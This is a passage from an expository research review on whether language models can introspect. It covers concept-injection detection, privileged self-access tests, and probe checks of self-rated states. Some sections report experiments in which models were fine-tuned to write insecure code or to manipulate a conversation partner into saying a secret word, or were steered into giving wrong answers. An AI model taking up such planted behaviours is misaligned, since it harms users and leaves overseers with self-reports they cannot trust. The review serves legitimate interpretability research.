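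The example is only an illustration. Its figures resemble Lindsey's for Claude Opus 4.1, but his 20 percent required the model to name the concept too. If Claude noticed 40 of 100 injections and named half of them, d′ would be 2.33 and c about 1.4. The result also depends heavily on a false-alarm rate that 100 trials can't pin down:

| True false-alarm rate | d′ | c | Unbiased yes/no | Two-way forced choice |
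|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.04 | 1.36 | 70% | 77% |
| 0.5% | 1.75 | 1.70 | 81% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 2.25 | 1.97 | 87% | 94% |

Control trials are also less informative here than in a human experiment. A person's nervous system varies from moment to moment, so each of 100 control trials samples different noise. A language model that reads the same text 100 times computes essentially the same activations each time, and only the random choice of tokens differs. A false-alarm rate of zero on one prompt may therefore not hold for other prompts.

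The calculation also assumes that evidence varies as much on injected trials as on the others. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found unequal spreads when three models judged facts. For the models with assistant training, one evidence distribution had 0.52 to 0.63 times the spread of the other. If the same were true of injections, with a ratio of 0.6 and the wider spread on injected trials, the same 20 hits and no false alarms would imply only about 73 percent correct in a two-way forced choice.

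### A signal that fades before the answer

The logit lens converts the activations at one of a model's middle layers into probabilities for the next token, as though that layer were the last. Lederman and Mahowald applied it to trials on which Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B had answered no despite an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on control trials, but the late layers suppressed it. Injections lowered the ratio on ordinary questions whose answer was no, so a general push towards yes doesn't explain the rise.

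In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They ended the injection before asking the model about it. The signal appeared at about layer 48 of 64. On injected trials, the probability of "yes" came close to 100 percent around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers, and Qwen's most likely answer was "no."

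The researchers then added a document to the prompt. It explained how a model's earlier activations can reach its later computation, and it included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The table gives the average probability of "yes" with and without an injection, and the d′ and c that these averages imply:

| Prompt | Yes, injection | Yes, no injection | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.13 | 2.81 |
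| With document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 2.15 | 1.33 |

The criterion fell, but that can't be the whole explanation. If d′ had stayed at 0.13 while the false-alarm rate rose to 0.8 percent, the hit rate would have reached only about 1.1 percent. A fixed reluctance would also subtract the same amount on every trial from the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so it wouldn't affect how much an injection changes them. But that change grew from about 0.4 to 4.4 with the document, so more of the signal in the middle layers reached the answer.

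This is unusual, because prompts often affect a model's criterion much more than its sensitivity. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts came from an AI, and the prompt stated what share did. Raising that share from 20 to 80 percent moved the criterion by 1.19 on average and d′ by only 0.14. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) finds the same pattern by analyzing when models refuse unsafe requests.

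The document also had no consistent effect across models. Accuracy here is the average of the rates of correct answers with and without an injection, so chance is 50 percent. It rose from 55 to 88.6 percent in Qwen2.5-72B but fell from 75.2 to 37.9 percent in Llama 3.3 70B. The document mainly encouraged false reports in Llama. Llama's false-alarm rate reached 97 percent, which, given its accuracy, implies that it answered yes on only about 73 percent of injected trials.

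Qwen-32B did best, at 84 percent, when the document was meaningless filler text and the model was asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient. This result is hard to interpret as detection because an injection makes a concept more active, so a model could correctly say that the concept was salient without having any information about an injection.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked whether the injections made Qwen more likely to say yes in general. The probability of a yes changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, but by up to 25.8 points on questions that people have misconceptions about, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, it changed more on those questions than on the question about the injection. With the informative document, however, it changed by 39.1 points on the question about the injection. Random patterns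 of the same size as the concept vectors changed the answer by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for real concepts.

In another test, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts and asked the model to identify it by choosing a number from a shuffled list. They read its choices from layer 62, before the signal had faded. Under the best prompt, the choices were right 99.9 percent of the time for "programming", 89 percent for "death" and 86 percent for "truth", but never for "cats" or "bread". Yes/no detection was at chance under that same prompt. This pattern resembles blindsight, except that the choices were not the model's actual answers.

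Denials in other experiments may hide a similar signal. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) says that models don't report injected pain states and calls Qwen's denials the closest precedent. Researchers can't tell from a model's words alone whether it has no signal, has a high criterion for reporting it, or loses it in the last layers.

### Choosing where and how strongly

A forced-choice question makes the model's willingness to say yes irrelevant. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared forced-choice and yes-or-no questions in Llama 3.1 8B, a model far smaller than those Lindsey tested.

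The researchers first asked whether the model had detected an injected thought in a sentence. Llama's answers usually favoured "no" by 3.96 units of log-odds. The most effective injection moved them 3.19 units towards "yes", so on average the answer would still have been "no". After subtracting the usual bias, the researchers could tell injected trials from control trials with 97.3 percent accuracy. But the same injection also caused a 3.22-unit shift in the answers to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across all layers and strengths, the two shifts were almost identical (correlation 0.999). In this model, the apparent detection was only a general shift towards "yes".

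The forced-choice results were very different. The model read ten sentences and had to say which one had received an injection. The researchers injected each sentence in turn to cancel any preference for a position. At the best setting, Llama was right 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. In signal detection terms, this corresponds to a d′ of about 2.9.

In the second task, two sentences each received an injection, and Llama had to choose the one with the stronger injection. The researchers then swapped the strengths and asked again. Accuracy was 83 percent for strengths of 3 and 7, and 73 percent for strengths of 2 and 6, with chance at 50 percent. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), which trains small models to introspect, adopted both tasks as measures because a general push towards answering yes can't raise the score on either.

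Llama's accuracy was high for injections in roughly the first six of its 32 layers and fell to chance for later ones. Hahami and colleagues traced this to two processes. Attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, located the altered sentence almost immediately, but the model needed many more layers to turn this into an answer. Meanwhile, the model's activations drifted back towards their normal values. A late injection left too few layers for the answer to form.

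These results show that Llama had information that its yes/no answers didn't use. They are weaker evidence that it detected an injection as such. The prompt told the model that one sentence contained an injected thought, so it could have chosen the sentence that attracted the most attention. GY may have done something similar when he told red from blue by the strength of a vague feeling.

### Separate components for whether and where

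In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou and colleagues combined the two kinds of question by showing models ten labeled words and asking them to name the position of an injection or answer "none". The study scored only the first token of the reply, so the models couldn't draw on anything they had written. On average, the three models named the correct position on 44 to 66 percent of injected trials and correctly answered "none" on 63 to 89 percent of control trials. One would expect lower rates for an arbitrary concept, because the researchers kept the 300 concepts that the models located best.

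They then looked for attention heads that affected the answer. In each model, a group of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they called gate heads, influenced whether the model named any position. One or two router heads in a later layer influenced which position it named.

To test the gate heads, the researchers reset their outputs on injected trials to the values from a matching trial without an injection:

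| Model | Named a position, control | Named a position, injected | Injected, gates reset | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.6% | 62.3% | 18.5% | 1.56 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2% | 74.7% | 39.3% | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12.2% | 76.2% | 19.3% | 1.88 | 0.30 |

The last two columns apply the usual formula, counting any named position as a yes. Resetting the gates can't affect control trials, because the gates' outputs already have those values there. The false-alarm rate therefore stays the same while the hit rate drops. These heads seem to carry much of the evidence that an injection occurred. The name "gate" suggests that they set a threshold, but a higher threshold would reduce false alarms too.

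There is direct evidence that a model can have information about an injection's location and still answer that nothing happened. When the researchers reset the gate heads but gave the router heads their outputs from an injected trial, the models still answered "none" on 54 to 76 percent of trials. In another experiment, they started from a control trial and inserted the gate outputs from an injection at one position and the router outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router's position on 38 to 40 percent of trials and the gate's position on only 3 to 5 percent. The two functions aren't completely separate, because the router heads also had some effect on whether the models named a position.

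Two controls address simpler explanations. When the researchers replaced a word in the text with the concept word and injected nothing, the models picked that position at most about 11 percent of the time. Random patterns as large as the injected concepts produced no more reports than control trials did. Zou and colleagues take the second result as evidence that the models don't just detect any large disturbance. But that comparison favors the concepts, because the researchers had selected them for being easy to locate and had not selected the random patterns.

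In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues describe a related mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. They also use the term "gates", but for features, which are recurring activation patterns that they extracted with a separately trained model. These gates promote the answer "no" and are most active when no concept is injected. Injected concepts activate many other features, which each provide weak evidence and together suppress the gates.

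Resetting the leading gates to their values without an injection lowered detection from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When the researchers began the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", the same reset lowered how often it correctly named the concept only from 57.7 to 46.2 percent. Reporting an injection and naming the concept therefore depend on partly different processes in this model too.

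### Lower threshold or better signal?

If models withhold reports because post-training has taught them to deny having thoughts, removing that habit should make them report more injections. Macar and colleagues tested this by removing the activation direction that makes Gemma refuse requests. Its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0 to 7.3 percent.

A lower criterion could explain the entire change. With d′ held constant, the new rates imply that the original false-alarm rate was about 0.12 percent, or one in 850 control trials, which could easily be mistaken for zero. This is good evidence that reluctance kept Gemma from reporting some of what it could detect.

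But post-training also made the models' reports more informative. Before it, Gemma claimed an injection on 42.3 percent of control trials and about 40 percent of injected trials, so its reports carried no information. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, training on example answers was not enough, and reports became informative only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Removing all of a model's post-training would therefore make it claim injections freely without making its reports more accurate.

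The researchers also trained a single vector that they added to Gemma's activations on every trial, whether or not they had injected a concept. The vector raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points on 100 concepts not used in training, with no false alarms. They interpret this mainly as the vector lowering the threshold for reporting what the model could already detect.

The interpretation that the vector only lowers the threshold for reporting fits the refusal result better than it fits standard signal detection theory. If this change alone raised the hit rate from 10 to 85 percent, the threshold must have dropped by 2.3 standard deviations. The false-alarm rate would then stay below 1 percent only if it started below about two in a million. This might still happen if the evidence barely varies between control trials, as one would expect when their text is nearly identical. More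 varied control trials, including odd instructions and unrelated questions asked under injection, would better test this interpretation.

The vector also improved naming by 21.9 points when the researchers had already supplied the "yes", so willingness to say yes can't be the only thing that changed. The training had rewarded correct names as well as correct detection, so the vector may have helped the model use the concept's pattern better.

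In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to detect injections. When tested on concepts it had not seen in training, the best model, a Qwen model, detected 95.5 percent of injections, up from 7.9 percent before training, and correctly named 71.2 percent of the concepts. The weakest model detected 43.3 percent of injections.

The training examples included random patterns for which the correct answer was no, so the models had to learn more than a tendency to say yes. In later tests, Gemma 2 9B rejected 94 percent of random patterns as large as the concept vectors. It also detected concept vectors calculated by other methods, but only if they pointed in a similar direction to the training vectors. The detection rate was 64 to 96 percent for methods whose vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the training vectors (1 means the same direction),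 and 0 to 9 percent for those below 0.3. The model had learned to detect a particular family of changes rather than abnormal processing in general.

The training improved sensitivity, but partly by using an existing process. In the trained Gemma, later layers gradually turned different injected patterns towards a shared direction, which the model reported as a detection. The untrained model transformed the patterns in a similarly predictable way, but the resulting direction didn't trigger reports in the trained model. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that training redirected an existing computation towards a new output. High accuracy after training therefore doesn't show that the original model could detect injections but was reluctant to report them.

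Being able to detect injected patterns also didn't help the trained models resist them. When the researchers injected patterns that promoted wrong answers, all five models they tested gave the intended wrong answer more often than before training, by 4 to 25 percentage points. This was partly because untrained models often wrote nonsense under strong injections, whereas the trained ones stayed fluent. Training also lowered Gemma's score on school mathematics problems from 82.8 to 13.0 percent, although applying the training changes at 90 percent strength recovered some of this loss without reducing detection.

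### Where the comparison with blindsight fails

The comparison with blindsight is most useful as a warning that a model's denials, or a low rate of reports, can be a poor guide to what information it has. Llama 3.1 8B could locate an injection even when its yes/no answers did not specifically indicate one, and Gemma reported far more injections after researchers weakened its tendency to refuse.

Signal detection theory explained GY's denials with one signal and one criterion, which is too simple for these models. Evidence can be strong at layer 60 and weak at layer 64, and different heads can carry information about whether and where an injection occurred. A model may therefore fail to report an injection because information in some of its layers never reaches the answer, a failure between reluctance and inability. A similar loss could occur in a patient's brain, but Azzopardi and Cowey could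 only infer it by comparing GY's sensitivity in two tasks. In a language model, researchers can change the relevant components and see whether the model then reports the injection.

The forced-choice comparisons are also less well controlled than those with GY, who was shown the same stimulus in both tasks. Hahami and colleagues used different ranges of injection strength for their yes/no and location tasks, so they can't directly compare d′ between the two. Macar and colleagues used the same injections for detection and naming, but injecting a concept can make the model more likely to name it even if the model detects nothing. In a closer equivalent of GY's tasks, researchers would inject a concept into one of two otherwise identical messages. On some trials they would ask the model about each message separately, and on others they would ask which of the two contained the injected concept.

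The denials also have different origins. GY reported normally before his injury, and his denials began with it. A language model has no earlier period of reliable reporting to compare with. The same post-training that teaches it to deny having thoughts also makes its reports of injections informative, so researchers can't assume that the denials hide otherwise accurate reports.

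## Could an outside observer do as well?

In an injection experiment, the text is the same whether or not the researcher has changed the activations, so someone who reads only the text can only guess whether they were changed. With most other self-reports, a reader may be able to do better than guess. For example, a model may say it is unsure about a question that anyone can see is hard.

Nisbett and Wilson's test for people also works for models. Researchers give an observer the model's input, or a record of its past behavior, and check whether the observer predicts the model's internal state as accurately as the model reports it. If so, the report's accuracy is not evidence that the model has privileged access to the state. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the model lacks such access either, because the model and the observer could arrive at their answers in different ways.

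### What the observer is allowed to know

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as having strict privileged access to a quantity if the model can access it because its internal states encode it, and an observer who knows only the model's input and output text can't reliably recover it.

A model's text input and parameters determine its activations, apart from small numerical differences, unless someone alters them directly. An observer with a copy of the model could therefore run it on the same text and read off any activation. Singh and colleagues require the input to carry little information about the state and the activations to carry a lot. No ordinary state of a model could meet this requirement if it were taken literally, so it makes sense only for an observer with limited means.

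Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, count a process as introspection only if it gives information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party with no special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. They give the example of a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone used on them while they slept, and correctly says they have a fever. Comșa and Shanahan's looser definition would count this as introspection because the fever helped cause the report, but the stricter one excludes it because anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

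Song, Lederman and colleagues also repeated the test in which a model writes a sentence and judges its own temperature setting. Four GPT and Gemini models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. The models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models, but none of these judgments were better than chance. The result shows that the models couldn't report their temperature, so there was no accurate report for an observer to match.

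### Models that predict their own answers

Binder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer questions about their own hypothetical responses, such as what the second character would be. As Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) describe the results in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, each model predicted its own responses better than other models that had learned the same facts about its behavior. A model also still predicted itself accurately after further fine-tuning had changed its behavior.

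Training the observer on the same facts makes this a much better test than asking an uninformed model to guess. But Song, Mahowald and Hu object that Binder and colleagues didn't control for how similar the models were. Even without access to another model's activations, a model with similar training would probably predict that model's responses better than a very different model would. A model is most similar to itself, so similarity alone could give it an advantage in predicting its own responses.

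*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes another limit that Binder and colleagues acknowledged. A model asked for the second character of its response could simulate itself by computing the response internally and then extracting that character. This would tell users what the model is going to say, but not why.

Self-simulation also seems to fail the criterion that compares the model with a third party using similar computation, because a third party could give the model the original prompt and read the second character of its response. Song, Lederman and colleagues nevertheless cite Binder and colleagues' result as evidence of privileged self-access. Whether it counts as such evidence depends on whether the observer may prompt the model or only study its past answers.

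### Comparing a model with its near twins

Song, Mahowald and Hu tested 21 open-weight models and took their similarity into account. Some of these models differed only in the random numbers with which their training began. In the first experiment, the models saw pairs of sentences that differed in one feature, which made one sentence grammatical and the other not. The researchers measured each model's preference in two ways:

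Direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

Stated preference = log P(answer "sentence 1") − log P(answer "sentence 2")

A model's direct preference between sentences comes from the probabilities it gives them, and its stated preference comes from its answers to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If the model uses its own probabilities to answer, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a very similar model.

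The researchers found no such advantage. They analyzed the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5 percent of the models disagreed. One model's stated preferences matched another's direct preferences better when the two models were more similar, but a model's stated preferences matched its own direct preferences no better than similarity alone would predict. The match was also not significantly better than the match with a version of the model trained from a different random start. Even within a single model, the correlation between the two kinds of preference never exceeded 0.25.

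A second experiment tested models on which of two words better continued a text, and again found no advantage for a model predicting itself. It included random sequences of words, for which no answer is correct, so two models could not agree just because both got the right answer. That kind of agreement can hide any such advantage.

The models were accurate on the grammar task by both measures, so they understood the questions. But the questions were about English, and the models could answer them without reporting anything about themselves. Linguists treat people's answers to such questions as introspective evidence of what those people know about their language. The experiments are good evidence against treating a model's answers the same way, but weaker evidence about what a model could report if someone asked about its own probabilities.

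### Labels computed from activations

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, asked models more directly about their activations. They adapted biofeedback, also called neurofeedback, in which people see a live measurement of their own brain or body and learn to influence it.

The researchers choose a direction in the model's activations. They run a sentence through the model, average its activations over the tokens, and calculate how far the average lies along that direction. Suppose the direction is (1, 0, −1). A sentence with average activations of (4, 2, 1) scores 4 − 1 = 3, and one with (1, 2, 3) scores 1 − 3 = −2. If the cutoff is 0, the first sentence gets the label 1 and the second gets 0. The researchers then show the model a series of labeled sentences and ask it to predict the label of a new one.

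The sentences described moral and immoral behavior. One direction came from a classifier trained to separate the two kinds using the model's activations. The others were principal components, the directions along which activations vary most from sentence to sentence. Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate with more examples. It was most accurate on the classifier's direction and, among the principal components, more accurate on those that explained more of the variation. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their activations, but said they were not claiming abilities beyond those seen in ordinary learning from examples.

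The labels also follow the meaning of the sentences. One sentence in this dataset is "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and another is the same except with "hated" in place of "loved". If kind sentences have one label and cruel ones the other, a model can continue the pattern just by understanding the sentences.

Singh and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, they shuffled the moral labels before training the classifier. The resulting direction still gave every sentence a definite label, but the labels no longer followed morality. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. Second, they trained simple classifiers to predict the principal-component labels from the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before any layer processes it. With the same number of examples, these classifiers did about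 as well as the models.

The second result is easier to interpret than the drop in accuracy with shuffled labels, because an observer who had only the words matched the model. Shuffled labels may be harder to learn even for a system that can read its activations, since it might need many more examples to work out which arbitrary direction the labels followed. The drop therefore shows how much the models relied on meaning, but doesn't prove that they had no access to their activations.

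Singh and colleagues also reexamined a study by Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. In it, models read text that contradicted something they had learned, for example by naming Rome as the capital of France. The researchers measured how strongly the activations favored the original belief (Paris) and the contrary one (Rome), and sorted each measurement into three levels. The models had to predict these levels from labeled examples. Singh and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the input embeddings of the subject and the contrary answer, here "France" and "Rome":

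| Model | Belief | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy | Always guessing the most common level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Original | 46% | 50% | 42% |
| Llama 3 70B | Contrary | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Original | 48% | 57% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Contrary | 42% | 50% | 57% |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the classifier trained on 450 examples and the models saw only 30. But the models showed little accuracy to explain. For the contrary belief, both models did worse than always guessing the most common level would have, although their examples were balanced and so didn't reveal which level that was.

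### Changing the state while the text stays the same

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected the pattern for the contrary belief without changing the text, and the models' predictions shifted accordingly. An observer who saw only the text couldn't have known about the change. Singh and colleagues reply that the models may compute their answers from the names in the question, and that the injection may alter this computation. That is a reasonable objection to calling the result self-monitoring, but the predictions still depended on the injected state, so they were grounded to some degree.

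The same kind of test can show that an accurate report is not grounded. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to report the strength of signals in their own activations. The reports were accurate when the signals arose naturally, but mostly inaccurate when the researchers changed them directly. The models had apparently learned to estimate each signal from other information that usually accompanied it. A revised training method, tested on neuron activations, fixed most of this problem without making reports of natural signals less accurate.

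Aoki and colleagues studied a related task, in which models have to change their activations instead of reporting them, and removed the clues in the text. Each model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, so it couldn't affect its score through its choice of words. The score, given after each turn, was calculated from the model's activations, but the model wasn't told how. Across four models and three datasets, the effects were small and inconsistent. Success in such tasks may therefore depend on models being free to choose their words, though a model that can't control a state might still be able to report it.

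### An observer that can read activations

The observer's advantage can be much greater if it sees the activations as well as the text. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a pattern into one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence they had altered. They also trained a simple classifier to find the sentence from the model's activations just before it answered.

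| Stage of training | Classifier | Model's answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% | 11.1% |

The released model clearly passes a test against observers who see only text, since they could do no better than 11.1 percent. Whether it meets the criterion based on computation is less clear. The classifier read the activations after layer 24 of 64, so each of its answers took less computation than the model's own. But the classifier first had to learn from 288 labeled trials, while the model was given no examples. Whether the model has privileged access therefore depends on whether an outside observer may see the activations and whether the classifier's training counts.

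The same kind of classifier also found the sentence 37.2 percent of the time in an untrained network with random parameters, so the information was present before the model had learned anything. Rubin and colleagues conclude that locating an injection may be fairly easy, because the injection leaves a readily detectable trace. They don't show that the model uses the same trace as the classifier.

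### Dispositions planted by fine-tuning

Some self-reports describe how a model tends to behave. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior, without describing it, and then asked the models about themselves. One model learned to choose risky gambles, another to write insecure code, and a third to get the other person in a conversation to say a secret word. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, used the same three tasks with open-weight models.

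When asked about its attitude to risk, the first model described its behavior accurately every time. The second did so in 82 to 85 percent of its answers, depending on the fine-tuning method. On the third task, accuracy was 56 to 72 percent, depending on the method and the secret word.

Anyone who had watched the first model gamble could have given the same description. But the model couldn't see a record of its choices when it answered. Plunkett and colleagues say that either the model has some access to its disposition, or learning to take risks also taught it to describe itself as a risk taker. Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest how the second could happen. The original training text may link insecure code with statements about writing insecure code, so fine-tuning on the code also makes the statements more likely.

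Bozoukov and colleagues found that replacing the fine-tuning with a single vector added to the activations produced almost the same self-descriptions. Such a vector might make everything related to risk more likely, including risky choices and the word "risk" in an answer. This would be like Lindsey's example of the model stimulated to say "love". The self-description would depend on the planted state, but the model wouldn't need to observe its behavior or represent its disposition.

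The vectors for risk and insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and neither worked well for the other task. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that this kind of self-awareness is specific to each domain. But the vectors may differ only because the behaviors do, and the same process could still turn both dispositions into descriptions.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Plunkett and colleagues planted preferences that are much harder to guess. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. For example, a model playing Macbeth chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, and the correct choice was the option with the higher weighted total. The training data included 50 choices for each character but not the weights.

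The researchers then had the models make new choices and estimated the weights that best explained them. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The table shows the correlation between these reports and the estimated weights:

| Source of the reported weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the planted preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
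| Model with the planted preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained each model to report the weights for half the characters and tested it on the other half.

The original models served as observers with only general knowledge, and their guesses were almost useless. Ordinary theories about people worked well for Nisbett and Bellows's outside observers, but they can't help here because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The models also couldn't infer the weights by rereading their choices, since they never chose and reported in the same conversation.

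An observer with a record of past choices would be much harder to beat. Plunkett and colleagues estimated the decision weights from such a record and treated those estimates as the correct answers. The models had also learned from 50 choices per character during fine-tuning. They may have picked up facts about Macbeth's taste in condos as they would from any text about Macbeth, without gaining access to how they make decisions. One could test this by training another model on the same choices, presented as a record of someone else's decisions, and asking it to report the weights.

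Training on accurate reports also helped with 100 new characters for whom the researchers had planted no preferences. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models must have learned more than how to look up planted weights. But because these characters' weights were not random, general knowledge could help another model guess them. If GPT-4o assumes that a character wants cheap cereal, another model may well assume the same. The fair comparison is therefore with a second model that has had similar training in reporting weights. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether their models introspect, and that fine-tuning may have taught the models to report the weights as a side effect.

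### Predicting errors from the question alone

The same comparison applies to confidence ratings, where the observer has to predict whether the model's answer is correct. Singh and colleagues cite research showing that models recall facts about common subjects more reliably than facts about rare ones. An observer who sees only the question could therefore predict many errors by noticing that it names something obscure.

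Researchers can test this by training a classifier on the text of many questions, labelled by whether the model answered each one correctly, and then testing it on new questions. If the classifier and the model's confidence ratings both have an AUROC2 of 0.75, the ratings are no evidence of privileged access. The classifier should score high on a mixture of questions about popular films and obscure chemistry, and close to 0.5 on questions that all look equally hard, so a baseline from one set of questions can't be used for another.

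Another useful check is whether adding the ratings to the classifier improves its predictions. The ratings and the classifier can have the same AUROC2 but make different mistakes, in which case combining them would show that the ratings contain information the question doesn't.

Researchers can also use a second model for comparison, as Song, Mahowald and Hu did for grammar. Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions:

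| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 600 | 100 |
| A wrong | 100 | 200 |

Suppose A's confidence is 90 on the questions both models get right, 10 on those both get wrong, and 50 on the rest. A's AUROC2 is 0.98, even though these ratings reflect only how hard the questions are for both models and would predict B's errors equally well. On the 200 questions that only one model gets right, A's ratings are all the same, so its AUROC2 is 0.5. If A had useful information about its own state, its ratings should do better than chance on these questions.

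Even a good score there would need a further check, because A may have learned, for example, that models like it are bad at arithmetic, and so lower its confidence on every arithmetic question. A classifier trained on A's past results could do the same. The opt-out study of GPT-4o controlled for difficulty in a similar way.

A rating can be grounded even if it fails all of these tests. Experiments that change a model's activations, like those on Gemma, show what the rating depends on. The comparison with an observer instead tests whether the rating reveals anything about the model's accuracy that the question and the model's past results don't.

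### People also rely on cues

One objection to this standard is that people might fail it too. Singh and colleagues cite Koriat's finding that people judge how well they will remember something from cues such as familiarity, not by inspecting the memory itself. They also cite the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who thinks people learn about their own attitudes through the same kind of inference they use to understand others. If human self-knowledge often works this way, it seems unfair to say that a model isn't introspecting just because it infers its state from cues.

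The objection is persuasive about the word "introspection", but it doesn't make a report more useful to someone who could have made the same inference. If the only reason a model warns that it may be wrong is that the question is about an obscure chemical, a user who already knows the chemical is obscure learns nothing new from the warning.

Relying on cues is also compatible with privileged access if the cues are internal. A person may infer that they know a name because it feels familiar, and their judgment can be more accurate than an observer's because nobody else can feel that familiarity. A model could likewise infer its confidence from how strongly its activations favor one answer over the others. Its ratings could then be more accurate than those of a classifier that sees only the question.

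## Checking ratings of inner states against the activations

Researchers have no correct answer against which to check a model's rating of how happy or focused it is, so they compare the rating with another measurement of the same state, taken from the model's activations.

This comparison can support three findings, and a study can establish one without the others. The report may correlate with the state. The state may cause the report, in which case the report is grounded. The report may also be specific to that state, meaning that it follows that state more closely than it follows other states or the general mood of the conversation.

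### How a probe reads a state

The reading usually comes from a probe, a simple classifier or direction that extracts a property from activations. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. For wellbeing, they had a model answer 20 neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is, once when told to be happy and once when told to be sad. At each layer, they subtracted the average activations for the sad answers from those for the happy ones, much as Lindsey built concept vectors. The probe score measures how far new activations lie along the resulting direction, so a high score means they resemble the activations behind the happy answers.

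Martorell and Bianchi tested the probes on new texts, such as "I feel light and excited about today." In the first model they studied, the average scores for opposite kinds of text were 1.67 to 3.60 standard deviations apart, depending on the state. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same texts to choose the best layer.

An accurate probe shows that a simple calculation can extract information from the activations that separates the two kinds of text. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, or what the information is about. The instructions for sadness specified "subdued, heavy, reflective wording", so the probe may measure a tone of writing. Martorell and Bianchi also cite Sofroniew and colleagues, who found that emotion probes respond to the emotions of any character in a text, not only the model's.

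A small test set can also make a useless probe look accurate. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered models' activations, trained probes on 144 examples to detect the alterations, and tested the probes on 48 examples. When Ferrara shuffled the labels, so that there was nothing to learn, about 5 percent of the probes still scored 62.5 percent or more.

### Ratings that rise and fall with the probe

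In their first study, posted in March 2026, Martorell and Bianchi generated 40 ten-turn conversations between Llama 3.2 3B and a simulated user, on topics such as meal planning. After each turn, they asked the model a question such as how happy it was "right now, from 0 to 9". They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that earlier ratings couldn't influence later ones.

Llama gave almost the same digit every time, much as models do when they rate their confidence. Martorell and Bianchi therefore averaged all ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, which a user who sees only the answer doesn't get. If a model gives 7 a probability of 60 percent and 8 a probability of 40 percent, its most likely answer is 7, but its weighted rating is 7.4.

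They later repeated the work with eight models and 100 conversations per model, and retitled it *Don't Ask*. The table shows the rank correlations between the weighted ratings and the probe scores:

| State | Llama 3.2 3B, first study | Average of eight models, revised study |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Interest | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Focus | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Impulsivity | 0.51 | 0.10 |

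The two studies also used different conversations and read the probes at different moments, so the drop may have several causes. But the larger study gives little reason to trust ratings of focus or impulsivity. The evidence for ratings of wellbeing and interest is better. In the first study, those ratings also correlated with the probe when different conversations were compared at the same turn, so the correlation didn't arise only because both measures drifted as the conversations went on.

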